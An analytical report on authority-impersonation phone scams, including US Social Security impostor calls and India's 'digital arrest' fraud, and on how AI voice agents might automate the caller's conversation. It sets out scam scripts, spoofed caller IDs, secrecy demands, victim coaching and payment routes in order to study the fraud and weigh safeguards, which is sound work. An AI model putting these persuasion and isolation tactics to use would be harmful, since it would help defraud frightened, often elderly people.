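# AI voice agents and coercive impersonation scams: what makes victims comply and which safeguards could reduce the harm

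## What coercive impersonation calls are and what a voice agent changes

An authority-impersonation scam is a fraud in which the caller claims to be an official, such as a police officer, tax inspector or benefits officer. The caller might tell a woman that her identity number has turned up in a drug case, that a judge has signed a warrant, and that she can avoid arrest only by paying at once or moving her savings into a "safe" account. A scammer no longer needs a person on the line for the whole call, because a voice agent, software that holds phone conversations and uses a language model to decide what to say, can play the official. How much harm this adds depends on how the scam works without voice agents and which of its steps they can do.

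A scam is coercive when it works by threatening a loss, such as arrest, a frozen bank account or deportation. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online and phone fraud from the US public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) defines extortion as taking money through intimidation or undue exercise of authority. Lottery and investment frauds instead promise a prize or large returns at little risk. A coercive call is harder to end because hanging up seems like a serious risk to someone who half believes there is a warrant, whereas ignoring a lottery call only means giving up a prize.

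Authority and threat do not always go together. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought a case over a scheme that posed as the government to sell health insurance. Sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish intimate images, does not require posing as an official. The overlap affects the counts because IC3 gives each complaint a single crime type. A fake officer who threatens arrest fits both "government impersonation" and "extortion", and a call that opens as a warning from Microsoft and ends with a fake FBI agent may be recorded as technical support fraud, a category with $2.1 billion in reported losses in 2025. Totals for government impersonation therefore probably miss some coercive calls.

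### From a list of numbers to laundered money

Between 2012 and 2016, call centres in Ahmedabad, India, took hundreds of millions of dollars from thousands of US residents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *24 Defendants Sentenced in Multimillion Dollar India-Based Call Center Scam* (2018) summarises the guilty pleas in the case, which cover almost the whole operation.

The call centres first built lists of targets from names and numbers they got from data brokers and other sources. Dialling those numbers takes little labour, since companies that route calls over the internet can carry enormous volumes. In a separate case, US prosecutors accused one such company, Sampark, of forwarding tens of millions of scam calls, according to ITPro's *US indicts Indian call center scammers*.

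When someone answered, a worker with a script took over. The Ahmedabad callers posed as staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, or of the immigration service. They said people owed the government money and would face arrest, prison, fines or deportation if they did not pay immediately. Later operations divide the conversation among several callers. In a scheme that ran from 2022 to 2025 and cost more than 650 victims over $48 million, the first caller often claimed to be from technical support or the Social Security Administration, then passed the frightened victim to someone posing as an FBI or Drug Enforcement Administration agent. News India Times' *Multimillion-dollar fraud probe in Maryland leads to call centers in India* reports that one victim who balked received a realistic arrest warrant by email. Callers also tell victims to keep the matter secret, and often keep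 them on the phone until they have paid.

Payment takes the scam beyond the phone call. The Ahmedabad victims bought stored-value cards or wired money. In a newer version described by the U.S. Department of Justice, the victim converts savings into cash or gold bars, hands them to a purported officer at home or at a petrol station, and receives a receipt that appears to come from the US Treasury. IC3 counted only about 725 complaints about gold couriers in 2025, but with reported losses of $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint.

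Then someone has to make the money untraceable. The Ahmedabad call centres used "runners" in the United States, who bought reloadable cards and sent the card numbers to India. Partners there registered the cards under stolen identities and loaded them with victims' money. The runners used the cards to buy money orders, which they deposited in other people's bank accounts for a fee or a percentage. The manager of a crew of runners in Chicago received the longest sentence in the case, 20 years. Little of the money is recovered. In the 2022–2025 scheme, the authorities recovered about $15,000, according to The Baltimore Banner.

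People are scarce at two points: in the conversation, and in the collection and laundering of the money. Staffing in a related fraud gives a sense of the proportions. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders of compounds that run romance-baiting scams, in which workers court victims by text message for weeks before steering them into fake investments. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did scripted conversation. The other 13% managed the operation, extracted the money, laundered it and ran the technology. The split does not carry over exactly, because a caller who threatens arrest may win belief and demand payment within the same hour, and a fraud that sends couriers to victims' doors needs more people to collect the money. Still, it suggests that conversation is the largest labour cost,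 and a voice agent can do that work, though it cannot collect gold bars from victims.

### How a voice agent holds a call

Developers build these agents in two main ways. In a cascade, speech recognition turns the other person's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Each stage adds delay, and the system also needs a detector to judge when the person has finished speaking. In the other design, a single speech model takes in audio and produces audio, and some of these models can listen while they talk. OpenAI's guide *Voice agents* recommends the cascade to developers who want to inspect the text between stages, for example to run a policy check before the agent speaks. Inspecting the text would also be useful to a company that monitors its customers for fraud.

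*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested two cascades and one OpenAI speech model, GPT-Live, on haggling over freight rates. A program played 47 recorded lines to each agent and timed the wait as a listener would hear it, in 77 calls per design. The median wait was between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds, while the most common gap in human conversation is under a fifth of a second. The cascades got about 13% of spoken amounts wrong, compared with about 3% for GPT-Live. In 5 of 30 cascade calls, an "ok" murmured over the agent's speech led to a recorded agreement.

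Those results come from default settings, and the cascades ran on a small, older language model. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) reports a cascade that produces its first audio in about 0.75 seconds, with the language model on the builder's own hardware. The two timings are not directly comparable, because the 0.75 seconds covers the software pipeline, while Popoca Moran and colleagues timed what reached the listener. Still, a pause of several seconds is a weak sign that the caller is a voice agent. When the model runs on the builder's own hardware, the model's developer also cannot monitor the calls or cut them off.

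A talking program needs two more parts to work as a caller. A telephone provider connects it to the phone network, and tools let the model act during the conversation, for example by looking up a record or logging an agreement. OpenAI lets approved organisations place outgoing calls with GPT-Live. The developer supplies written instructions, the number to dial and the caller number to pass to the phone provider. The software can transfer the call to someone else, and a connected call can last up to two hours.

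A robocall plays the same recording to everyone who picks up, so it automates only the dialling and the first few sentences. Anyone who responds must reach a human before the scam can go further. A voice agent can answer a question like "Which court?" and continue without handing the call to a human.

Voice cloning, which produces synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person, is a separate technique. A voice agent can use a stock voice, as in OpenAI's example, and few people know what an officer at their tax agency sounds like. A clone helps the scammer only when the victim knows the voice or can check it against a recording. Callers can also alter their own speech as they talk. An FBI investigator in the Maryland case said that some used software and AI to sound more American, which involves neither an agent nor a clone. These uses of AI change different parts of the scam,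 but official statistics do not separate them.

### What victims report losing

Between January 2025 and July 2026 the FBI received nearly 61,000 complaints about people posing as police or government officials, with losses of more than $1.6 billion, according to its public warning *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (updated 17 September 2026). Scammers made first contact mainly by phone, and most complaints involved an accusation of crime. The FBI also gave figures for some pretexts, and the average loss per complaint varies widely among them.

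| Pretext | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign police or diplomats threaten extradition or a cancelled passport | 1,809 | $140 million | about $77,000 |
| Threat to a medical licence | 3,322 | $37 million | about $11,000 |
| Missed jury duty or court date | 6,833 | $36 million | about $5,000 |
| Passport or licence about to expire | 496 | $348,000 | about $700 |
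| All complaints | nearly 61,000 | over $1.6 billion | about $26,000 |

The foreign-police calls made up 3% of complaints and nearly 9% of losses. The higher average loss per complaint doesn't show whether the pretext makes more people pay or makes each payer pay more. The calls target foreign nationals, international students and members of particular ethnic communities, and the FBI notes that victims find it hard to check a threat from unknown officials overseas. Some of these scammers wear fake uniforms and sit in mock government offices.

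The table's average of $5,000 per jury-duty complaint also doesn't directly measure what payers lost, because many people complain without having lost money. Of the roughly one million people who reported imposter scams of all kinds to the FTC in 2025, about four in five reported no loss, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz (2026). Reported losses totaled $3.5 billion, so the mean for those who paid was about $17,500, or 25 times the median. A small number of very large losses accounts for most of the total. If one in five of the jury-duty complainants had paid, they would have lost about $26,000 each on average, and almost no one would have lost an amount close to $5,000.

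Government impersonation complaints to IC3 rose from about 17,300 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and reported losses rose from about $405 million to $798 million. People who gave their age as 60 or over reported more than half of the 2025 losses. Subtracting the 2025 totals from the September figures leaves about 28,600 complaints and $800 million in losses for the first seven months of 2026, about as much money as in all of 2025. This assumes that the FBI used the same category in both counts.

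Reported losses to government impersonators also rose in the FTC's figures, though less steeply, from $789 million to about $920 million in 2025. Reported losses to all fraud that year were about $16 billion. Reports about government impostors rose by 40%, far faster than the losses, and the FTC (2026) attributes part of that rise to text messages demanding unpaid road tolls. Those messages threaten people without requiring a conversation. The FTC's database also includes reports from other agencies, so adding its totals to the FBI's would risk counting some victims twice. Neither agency's figures include victims who never report, and an FTC official told reporters that reported losses are a fraction of the real ones (The Spokesman-Review, *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*).

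### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI's 2025 report labels 22,364 complaints as related to AI. They account for $893 million in losses, about 4% of the $20.9 billion that IC3 recorded. For government impersonation, the label covers less than 1% of both complaints (260 of 32,424) and losses ($7.1 million of $798 million).

That is hard to reconcile with press accounts. Government Executive (2026) reported the near-doubling of complaints alongside a wider surge in impersonation fraud driven by AI voice and messaging tools. If AI drove much of the increase, very few victims mentioned it.

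IC3's AI label means only that the complaint refers to AI, so the count leaves out any synthetic voice, chatbot-written script or software-altered accent that the victim did not notice. The count may also include scams that did not use AI, because a complainant may wrongly suspect that a human caller was a machine, or an investment scam may have advertised an "AI trading" product. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-labelled losses. The label does not distinguish voice agents from cloned voices or faked videos, and there is no trend data because IC3 did not record the label in 2023 or 2024.

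The FBI argues that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved, and cites the gap between $632 million in AI-labelled investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses. That may well be true, but the gap does not establish it, because it would be the same if most of those scams had used no AI. The 1% figure for government impersonation is based on mentions of AI, so it is not a safe upper or lower limit on AI's part in these calls.

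### The loss formula

Complaint data cover only the last stage of the scam. To see what a voice agent or a safeguard might change, it helps to split the total into factors:

Total loss = calls placed × share answered × share who engage × share of those who pay × average payment.

In an invented example, a call centre places 1,000,000 calls. One in ten people answers (100,000), one in twenty of those stays to talk (5,000), and one in fifty of those pays (100). At $5,000 each, the victims lose $500,000 in total. Halving the number of calls, any one of the three rates, or the average payment would halve that loss.

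Safeguards act at different points along this chain. An AI provider that refuses to run scam calls, or closes the accounts behind them, reduces the number of calls placed. A phone company that blocks calls from faked numbers reduces the share that are answered. Limits on voice cloning can matter only where a familiar voice makes more people engage or pay. A warning during the call is meant to make fewer people pay.

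The factors also affect one another, because scammers can make up for a loss in one by increasing another, at a cost. If each of those 5,000 conversations lasts half an hour, together they take 2,500 hours, a week's work for about sixty people. If call blocking halves the share of calls answered, the call centre can dial twice as many numbers to keep the same staff equally busy. If in-call warnings halve the share of people who pay, it needs twice as many conversations to make the same money, and so another sixty people. With human callers, the second loss is much more expensive to offset. Voice agents narrow that difference because the extra conversations don't need extra staff.

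## The Social Security impostor calls: how the script works on victims

Hundreds of thousands of Americans have reported what Social Security impostors told them, and their reports show what happens during a scam call. In 2018 impostors began phoning in the name of the Social Security Administration (SSA), the US agency that pays state pensions and issues the numbers that banks and government offices use to identify people. By the spring of 2019, largely because of these calls, Americans were reporting fake government officials to the FTC more often than any other type of fraud. DeLiema, who studies fraud at the University of Minnesota, and Witt, a data analyst at the FTC, analysed the complaints about the Social Security calls in *Mixed Methods Analysis of Consumer Fraud Reports of the Social Security Administration Impostor Scam* (2021).

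The call usually began with a recording that said the listener's Social Security number faced suspension because of criminal activity and urged them to press 1 to speak to an official. Anyone who did so reached a live person, who accused them of drug trafficking and money laundering and warned that the government was about to freeze their accounts. The supposed official said that to avoid arrest and protect their money, the victim had to withdraw it quickly and buy gift cards, pay cash into a cryptocurrency machine or wire the money to the people handling the case. The scammers promised that a government officer would return the money the next morning, but by then they had redeemed the cards.

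The first stage of this scam, a recorded message, was automated before language models could hold a phone conversation. The recording also filtered targets, because people who pressed 1 had heard a strange accusation and chosen to hear more, and the call centre paid workers to talk only to them. Some, though, pressed 1 just to collect details for their complaint. Several people who lost nothing told the FTC that the robotic message had alerted them to the scam, and one phoned a local SSA office because the message sounded computer-generated. A voice agent that opened the call might not give itself away so quickly. It would spend time on people who would never have pressed 1, but running it costs little.

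### What the callers did

DeLiema and Witt read 600 complaints from Consumer Sentinel, the FTC's complaint database, 200 from each year from 2018 to 2020. They deliberately chose 450 of these, or three-quarters, from people who had lost money. They used only complaints that people had typed themselves, because FTC staff write up the ones that arrive by phone. For each complaint, they noted the caller's threats and tactics, the emotions the writer described, and anything that had interrupted the scam.

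Researchers compared the tactics with the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of persuasion. People tend to return favours (reciprocity), copy others like themselves (social proof), act in line with what they have already said or done (commitment and consistency), agree with people they like (liking), defer to apparent power or expertise (authority), and hurry when something, including time, is running out (scarcity). Authority, reciprocity, liking and scarcity were prominent in the complaints.

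Callers signalled authority in many small ways. They made the numbers of real SSA offices and police departments appear on the victim's phone. When one sceptical victim asked for proof, the caller suggested looking the number up online, and the search led to the SSA's own website. Callers gave out badge and case numbers and had victims fetch a pen to write them down. They cited invented laws and called gift cards "federal lockers" or "safety vouchers". In more than 50 of the 600 complaints, callers said the US Marshals were involved. They named the Drug Enforcement Administration in 30 complaints and the FBI in 28. A victim who pushed back might get a second call from a "local police officer", who told them to obey the SSA official or face immediate arrest. In 44 complaints the caller already had personal details, such as the victim's Social Security number or old addresses. DeLiema and Witt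 report that these callers were more likely to get money, but give no figure.

Callers used reciprocity and liking after the accusation. When the victim denied the charges, the caller claimed to believe them and offered to help clear their name. One caller let a victim choose between paying a lawyer to contest the charges in court in Texas and settling remotely through an "Alternate Dispute Resolution", and the victim chose to settle. Someone who has just received such a concession may feel they owe cooperation in return, and the caller now seems likeable. One impostor "kindly" let a victim go home to feed the dog between gift card purchases. The two principles are hard to tell apart in practice, and DeLiema (2022) named authority, scarcity and reciprocity but not liking in *Government Imposter Scams*, later testimony to a federal council on elder abuse.

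The callers rushed victims by telling them that unless they acted at once, they would be arrested and lose access to their bank accounts, often for nine years. One victim described a caller as "very smooth and always in my ear".

Callers also demanded secrecy, which is not on Cialdini's list. They claimed that telling anyone would endanger the victim's family or lead the government to freeze the victim's assets, and that it was illegal to hang up, mute the call or put it on speaker. They coached victims on what to tell bank tellers and shop staff.

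The complaints show what the callers did, but not which tactics worked. Threats of arrest appear in 312 of the 600 complaints, drug charges in 220 and money laundering in 165. Finding out whether the threat of arrest made people more likely to pay would require a comparison with similar calls that lacked it, which a complaint database can't provide. The counts are also uncertain, because some people may have been threatened with arrest but not mentioned it. Researchers can test the effect of a single feature only by staging calls and varying that feature.

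### Frightened of arrest but not of the caller

In *Confirm Not Command*, an article in the *British Journal of Criminology*, Carter (2023) used discourse analysis, the close study of how people talk, to examine phone conversations between fraudsters and their victims. Carter found that fraudsters win victims' compliance "without causing them alarm". They establish a relationship, groom the victim, and set up an expectation that the victim will follow through. Because the fraudsters imitate the norms of ordinary conversation, the victim cannot recognise the situation as harmful and sees no reason to escape.

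It is not obvious how this fits a call that opens with a drug-trafficking charge. The two accounts are compatible, I would argue, if

 the victim's fear is directed at something other than the caller. In the Social Security script the danger comes from a warrant, a frozen account, or the "real" criminals who have stolen the victim's identity. The caller offers protection from all of these, so a frightened victim has a reason to stay on the line. One victim, whose fears had grown during the call, still wrote that the callers "generally made it seem like they were on my side".

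DeLiema and Witt found some vicious abuse by callers in the complaints, including threats of rape, but mostly after the victim had refused to go on and was about to hang up. They could not tell whether the abuse made anyone start cooperating again. Some victims realised the call was a scam when the "official" became unprofessional or made demands that were too implausible or relentless.

Recordings of other phone scams show a similar mixture of pressure and warmth. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (2023) used statistical models to identify the stages of the scammers' scripts in 90 hours of transcripts. The callers generally showed little emotion, but they used anger to bully people into complying and friendly chat to relax them in the last stage before payment. However, most of the recordings come from people who pretended to fall for the scam and ended by telling the scammer off, according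 to Macquarie University's *Tricks used by phone scammers exposed in new study*. The recordings are therefore better evidence of how callers behave than of what persuades a frightened person, and the pretence may have provoked some of the anger.

Carter concludes that these findings cast doubt on current public advice about fraud. The Social Security calls suggest one reason, which is that a warning about threatening callers may not help someone who thinks the caller is the only person trying to prevent their arrest.

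### Whether fear and deference lead to payment

Fear could lead victims to comply by making it harder to think. DeLiema and Witt draw on a 1980s theory, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, in which people either examine a message carefully or judge it by simple cues, such as an official title. Strong emotion makes them more likely to rely on the cues. Many victims described their experience this way, and one wrote of having "finally" come to their senses "after the damage was done".

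The evidence that fear leads to payment is weaker than these accounts suggest. Words such as "scared", "terrified" or "shaking" appear in 63 of the 600 complaints, and 94% of those 63 people had lost money. But the researchers selected the sample so that 75% had lost money. About 59 of the 450 people who paid (13%) used such words, compared with 4 of the 150 who did not pay (3%). The difference is real, but most people who paid used no such word, and people who lose money also write longer complaints, with more room to describe how they felt.

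DeLiema and Witt also used software to count emotional words in 209,344 complaints, adjusting for the length of each complaint. They treated a reported loss of at least $1 as compliance. Each additional word that the software linked to anticipation was associated with 49% higher odds of a loss, each anger word with 41% higher odds, and each trust word with 14% higher odds. Each fear word was associated with 5% lower odds of a loss, but with a nearly 5% larger loss among people who had lost money.

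These results are weaker evidence about emotion than they seem. The software's dictionary counts "officer", "badge" and "bank" as trust words, "immediately" and "time" as anticipation, and "criminal" and "illegal" as both fear and anger. Someone who describes the script in detail will therefore score highly whatever they felt, and people who went through the whole scam have more of the script to describe. People also wrote their complaints after they knew it was a scam. Victims mostly expressed anger when looking back, and their most common reaction after the scam was shame, so the complaints may understate how frightened they were at the time.

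Another possibility is that some people are easier to scam because they defer to authority. Modic and Lea's *Scam Compliance and the Psychology of Persuasion* concludes from two surveys that authority influences compliance, but its figures do not support this. The surveys scored people on trust in authority, with items such as "I trust in information offered to me by authorities", and on susceptibility to social influence, need for consistency and weak self-control. In the first survey, of 284 students, the authority score did not predict whether people found scams plausible, gave scammers information or lost money.

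The second survey had 429 respondents from a university, a technology news site and a forum for scam victims. In it, Modic and Lea call authority a strong predictor of having responded to a scam in the previous three years, but their table gives an odds ratio of 0.45, meaning that each extra point of trust in authority was associated with less than half the odds of responding. The estimate is shaky, though people who trust officials may really have been less likely to respond. The analysis included only 27 people who had responded, and it used eight predictors, one of which, being male, appeared to multiply the odds by 25.

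Weak self-control was a better predictor: it was linked to losing money to a scam in the first survey and to responding to one in the second. But the surveys asked mainly about lotteries, fake cheques, online auctions and other offers of gain, so they provide little evidence about threats of arrest. In *We will make you like our research*, Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) replaced the questionnaire with one that measures ten traits, none of which is deference to authority. They acknowledged that the earlier studies had not established beyond doubt that their results applied to real life.

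### Who reported losing money

Between January 2018 and August 2021, Consumer Sentinel received more than 303,000 complaints about the Social Security scam. About 4% came from people who had lost money, nearly $90 million in all. DeLiema and Witt think the share of calls that succeeded is much lower, because most people who got a call neither paid nor complained. The 4% also doesn't match any of the rates in the loss formula, because those are based on calls placed and answered, not on complaints.

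The number of victims is also uncertain. DeLiema and Witt cite an estimate that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to the FTC or the Better Business Bureau. If that rate held here, the roughly 12,000 people who reported losses would represent about 250,000 victims.

Younger people were more likely to report a loss, but older victims lost more. The table compares each age group with people in their thirties, adjusting for factors such as neighbourhood and the year of the complaint. Because few people in the data lost money, a difference in odds is close to a difference in probability.

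| Age | Odds of reporting a loss | Average loss among those who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 19 and younger | 96% higher | 47% lower |
| 20–29 | 104% higher | 23% lower |
| 50–59 | 17% lower | no clear difference |
| 70–79 | 30% lower | 40% higher |
| 80 and older | 43% lower | 93% higher |

The age pattern may partly reflect who reports the calls. Retired people may have more time to report a call when they lost no money, which would make younger people look more vulnerable by comparison. But younger people may also be easier to deceive, because they have had fewer dealings with the SSA and see fewer warnings on television news. Older victims may lose more because they have more savings, or because those who live alone talk to the caller for longer before anyone notices.

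The FTC does not ask people about race, so DeLiema and Witt used the racial make-up of each complainant's postal area. The odds of a reported loss were 50% higher in areas where more than three-quarters of residents were Black than in areas where fewer than 5% were. Immigrants and others with little experience of US agencies may be easier to deceive, or, as DeLiema told the council, people in these communities may complain only once they have lost money.

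Reporting habits seem to affect the yearly figures a good deal. The odds that a report involved a loss were 52% higher in 2020 than in 2018, yet DeLiema and Witt found no change in the callers' story or tactics. One explanation they offer is that fewer people who had lost nothing reported the calls as they became familiar.

How people paid made the largest difference to the amount:

| Payment method | Share of victims | Median loss |
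|---|---|---|
| Gift or reload card | 69.7% | $1,500 |
| Cryptocurrency | 6.4% | $4,900 |
| Cash | 3.0% | $13,000 |
| Bank account or debit card | 1.9% | $1,000 |
| Wire transfer | 1.2% | $18,000 |
| Credit card | 1.1% | $1,000 |
| Other | 16.6% | $1,990 |

Shutting off gift cards would therefore affect the most victims, but it could raise the average payment if callers moved the remaining victims to cash or wire transfers. Average payments by those methods are probably higher partly because callers steer people with large savings towards them, so the table does not show how much a given victim would have lost by another method.

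### What stopped people from paying

Most of the 150 people who lost nothing seem to have recognised the scam from the start. Many relied on what they already knew about the agency. One wrote, "Social Security won't call me, they will send letters". Others were unsure, but hung up and rang the SSA or another agency themselves. A sizeable group gave the caller personal information before becoming suspicious. DeLiema and Witt cite a separate study by DeLiema and two colleagues, which found that people who already knew about the particular scam were 40% to 60% less likely to pay.

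Once the caller had convinced someone, it often took another person to make the victim realize the call was a scam. DeLiema and Witt group the people who stepped in into shop staff and bank tellers, police officers, friends and relatives, SSA employees, and financial institutions, but do not count how often each did so. Some victims told someone what was happening after hours of driving from shop to shop on the phone. One called a sister, who had just heard about the scam on the news. Others drove to a police station and handed the phone to an officer, and one flagged down a patrol car. The police and the SSA always told victims who asked that it was a scam and that they should hang up.

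A supermarket manager got past the caller's coaching when the victim tried to buy six more gift cards. The caller had warned that staff might ask why and told the victim to say the cards were for the children. When the victim gave this answer, the manager asked whether someone had told them to say it. The victim answered without the caller hearing, by pointing at the phone and nodding.

Most of the complaints mention no intervention by shop staff, even when the victim had visited six or more shops and spent $1,000 on cards in each. When staff did step in, the victim had usually already bought cards elsewhere.

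Callers also adapted to obstacles. Card companies often declined gift card purchases made on credit, so most callers told victims to withdraw cash first. When bank staff advised against a wire transfer, some callers switched to gift cards. One teller suspected something was wrong with a $1,500 withdrawal but allowed it, and by the time the bank called to warn the customer, the money was in a Bitcoin account.

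In the 2022 testimony, DeLiema argued that warning signs are not enough because they rely on people in distress to detect the scam. Many of the signs that DeLiema and graduate students photographed in Minnesota shops were also vague, too small or worn, and some warned only about the older tax scam. DeLiema wanted managers to back clerks and tellers who refuse a suspicious sale. DeLiema also wanted tills to prompt a question when a purchase exceeds a threshold such as $150, and to enforce an upper limit that staff could not get around by splitting the purchase.

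None of this helps a victim who recognises the scam only after reading out the card numbers. Card issuers typically told these victims that the money was already gone, sometimes minutes after the purchase. DeLiema and Witt therefore suggest a 24-hour hold before anyone can redeem a new card online, which would give the victim time to talk to someone and ask for the money back.

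## Digital arrest: holding a victim on the line for hours or days

Social Security impostors usually needed to hold a victim for a few hours, long enough for the victim to buy gift cards at several shops. In India, impostors have controlled victims for days in a scam known there as "digital arrest". A caller posing as a police officer or investigator tells victims that they are under arrest and must stay at home, in contact by phone or video, until investigators clear them. Indian law has no such procedure. A longer hold lets the callers take several payments, but it also gives the victim, the family and the bank more time to notice the fraud, so the callers work hard to isolate the victim.

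### Two weeks in Ambala

Between 3 and 16 September 2025, an elderly couple in Ambala, in the Indian state of Haryana, lost their life savings to scammers they dealt with only by phone and video call. The callers claimed to be from the courts, the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), which is India's federal investigation agency, and the Enforcement Directorate, which pursues money laundering. The Supreme Court of India's *In Re* (2025), the order that opened proceedings on the couple's complaint, lists the forged documents. An "arrest order" carried the stamps of a directorate officer in Mumbai and of a court, and a "freeze order" cited the money-laundering statute. Both were dated the first day of the fraud. A "surveillance order" had forged judges' signatures, and the callers also showed the couple fake Supreme Court orders over WhatsApp and on video.

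The papers gave official reasons for the callers' demands. The freeze order made the couple's savings part of the case, and the surveillance order would have explained why someone had to watch them. Threatened with arrest and the seizure of their property, the couple sent ₹1.055 crore (10.55 million rupees, about $120,000) in several bank transfers.

The wife, who is 73, wrote to the Supreme Court that the callers had virtually "detained" her and her husband, according to the journalist Anand. Although nobody had physically locked the couple in, the Ambala police also treated it as a detention, and the offences they registered include wrongful confinement, extortion and cheating.

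Vision IAS, an Indian exam-coaching company, outlines a common script for its students. The first caller says that a parcel in the victim's name contains illegal goods, or that the victim's identity is linked to a crime. A "senior officer" then takes over, often on video with a police station as the backdrop. The officer tells the victim not to disconnect and to move money into supposed central-bank accounts for "fund verification", and says it will be returned afterwards. India's home ministry warned in May 2024 that callers use uniforms and studios modelled on police stations, and make some victims stay visible on Skype or a similar service until they pay. The industrialist S. P. Oswal, who lost ₹7 crore that August, told Indian reporters that the scammers watched him on camera around the clock, ordered him to tell nobody, and held an online hearing before a man posing as the Chief Justice.

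### Fewer complaints, larger losses

The Indian government counts these cases through its National Cybercrime Reporting Portal. The figures up to February 2025 come from a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, and cover "digital arrest scams and related cyber crimes". The 2026 figures come from a government report to the Supreme Court, summarised in Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026). The table gives monthly averages because the periods differ in length.

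| Period | Complaints per month | Reported losses per month | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5,100 | ₹28 crore | ₹56,000 |
| 2024 | 10,300 | ₹161 crore | ₹157,000 |
| January–February 2025 | 8,900 | ₹105 crore | ₹119,000 |
| January–August 2026 | 2,700 | ₹81 crore | ₹295,000 |

The portal received 123,672 complaints in 2024, with losses of ₹1,936 crore (about $230 million). SCC Online's *From RBI SOPs to a Call "Kill Switch"* (2026) gives 58,239 complaints for 2025 and 16,377 for the first half of 2026. By the end of August, the 2026 count had reached 21,928, with losses of ₹647 crore.

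Most of the decline, which the Supreme Court called encouraging, happened during 2025. Monthly complaints in July and August 2026 were about the same as in the first half of the year. Between 2024 and 2026, complaints per month dropped by almost three-quarters and losses by half, so the average loss per complaint nearly doubled. The callers may have turned to richer victims or held them for longer. People who hang up on a familiar script may also have stopped reporting it, as DeLiema and Witt suspected of the Social Security calls.

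The court has relied mainly on the CBI. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Directs CBI To Investigate Digital Arrest Scam Cases* reports that on 1 December 2025 the judges directed the agency to investigate digital arrest and asked the states for their consent. They also let it pursue bankers and the networks of "mule" accounts that receive the money, according to Free Press Journal. By August 2026 the CBI had registered ten cases. In one, it identified 238 victims, 67 accounts that had received money directly from them, and about ₹80 crore in transactions, and it searched 93 places in 16 states.

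Ten cases is a small number compared with tens of thousands of complaints, partly because the CBI set itself a minimum loss of ₹10 crore for taking a case, a threshold recorded in the Supreme Court of India's *In Re* (2026). The Ambala couple lost about a tenth of that, so their complaint, which started the proceedings, would not have qualified on its own. A committee of government departments has since asked the CBI to consider lowering the threshold and to add together the losses from frauds by the same network.

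The judges also suggested that the government make digital arrest a separate offence, according to Roy's *Supreme Court calls for separate offence on digital arrests*. In October 2026 they sought to make banks liable for victims' losses, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026). On 30 November they ordered banks to release frozen money within 48 hours of a refund order, unless the bank gives specific reasons in writing.

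Refunds have so far been small. By August 2026 the authorities had returned ₹18.05 crore to victims in 36,290 cases, or about ₹5,000 per case. That total covers cyber fraud in general, not only digital arrest, yet it is less than 1% of what digital arrest victims reported losing in 2024 alone.

### Foreign police and students abroad

Callers used the same methods on Chinese people living overseas before the term "digital arrest" became widely known in India. In a 2023 warning, the FBI described callers who pose as Chinese police, accuse the victim of a financial crime, and demand video and audio monitoring 24 hours a day, supposedly to protect the investigation or prove the victim's innocence. They forbid the victim to discuss the case or search for it online. These calls have the highest average loss in the FBI's figures.

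Distance makes such a threat hard to check, and it can also let callers use the victim's silence to extort money from the family. In December 2023 a 17-year-old Chinese exchange student disappeared in Utah. Callers had persuaded him to hide in a tent in the winter countryside, and his parents in China paid about $80,000 because they believed he had been kidnapped. Police found him alone. In such "virtual kidnappings", isolating the victim keeps other people from interrupting the fraud and also makes the ransom demand believable.

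Other callers impersonate officials of the country where the student now lives. In *Hello. This is the IRS calling*, Bidgoli and Grossklags studied scams in which callers threatened international students at Penn State, a US university, with immediate arrest or deportation. They analysed 53 campus police reports from 2014 to 2016 and interviewed 16 students. They report that students who had heard about the scams were much better placed to avoid losing money. The study covers few people, and many of those who reported a call had not paid, but its result fits the Social Security complaints, in which prior knowledge also protected people. Deportation gives callers an additional threat to use against newcomers, since it has no force against a citizen.

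### Why people obey an officer on a screen

In October 2026 the Chief Justice of India asked in court what kind of people believe they can be arrested on a mobile phone (Jain, 2026, *What Kind Of People Believe They Can Get Arrested On Mobile?*). Part of the answer comes from research on obedience, in which bystanders have also wrongly assumed that few people would comply.

*Digital arrest in the cyber age* (Robert, Singh and colleagues, 2026) bases its explanation of why victims comply on experiments by the US psychologist Stanley Milgram. In the early 1960s, Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the volunteers did not know were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 continued to the highest level because a man in a lab coat told them to. Robert and colleagues infer that people obey anyone who seems to hold legitimate authority, and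 that they obey no less when that person is not physically present. Their paper is conceptual and contains no data of its own.

Milgram's data cast doubt on the second inference. When the experimenter left the room and gave orders by phone, only about a fifth of the volunteers continued to the maximum shock. Some gave weaker shocks than ordered and lied about it. People seem much less likely to obey someone who cannot see what they are doing. If so, the camera matters in a digital arrest because it restores some of the supervision that an ordinary phone call lacks.

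A hospital experiment published in 1966 comes closer to an impostor's call. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" phone 22 nurses, each alone on a ward, and order a dose of an unfamiliar drug at twice the maximum printed on the label. Hospital rules did not allow such orders by phone. Twenty-one of the nurses set out to give the drug, and an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would refuse.

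In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug that nurses knew well and let them consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 went along with the order. Because both conditions changed at once, the study cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of company, though digital arrest callers try to deny their victims both. Neither hospital study involved a threat. The nurses were doing their ordinary work and had good reason to trust doctors, so the results provide evidence about authority but little about fear.

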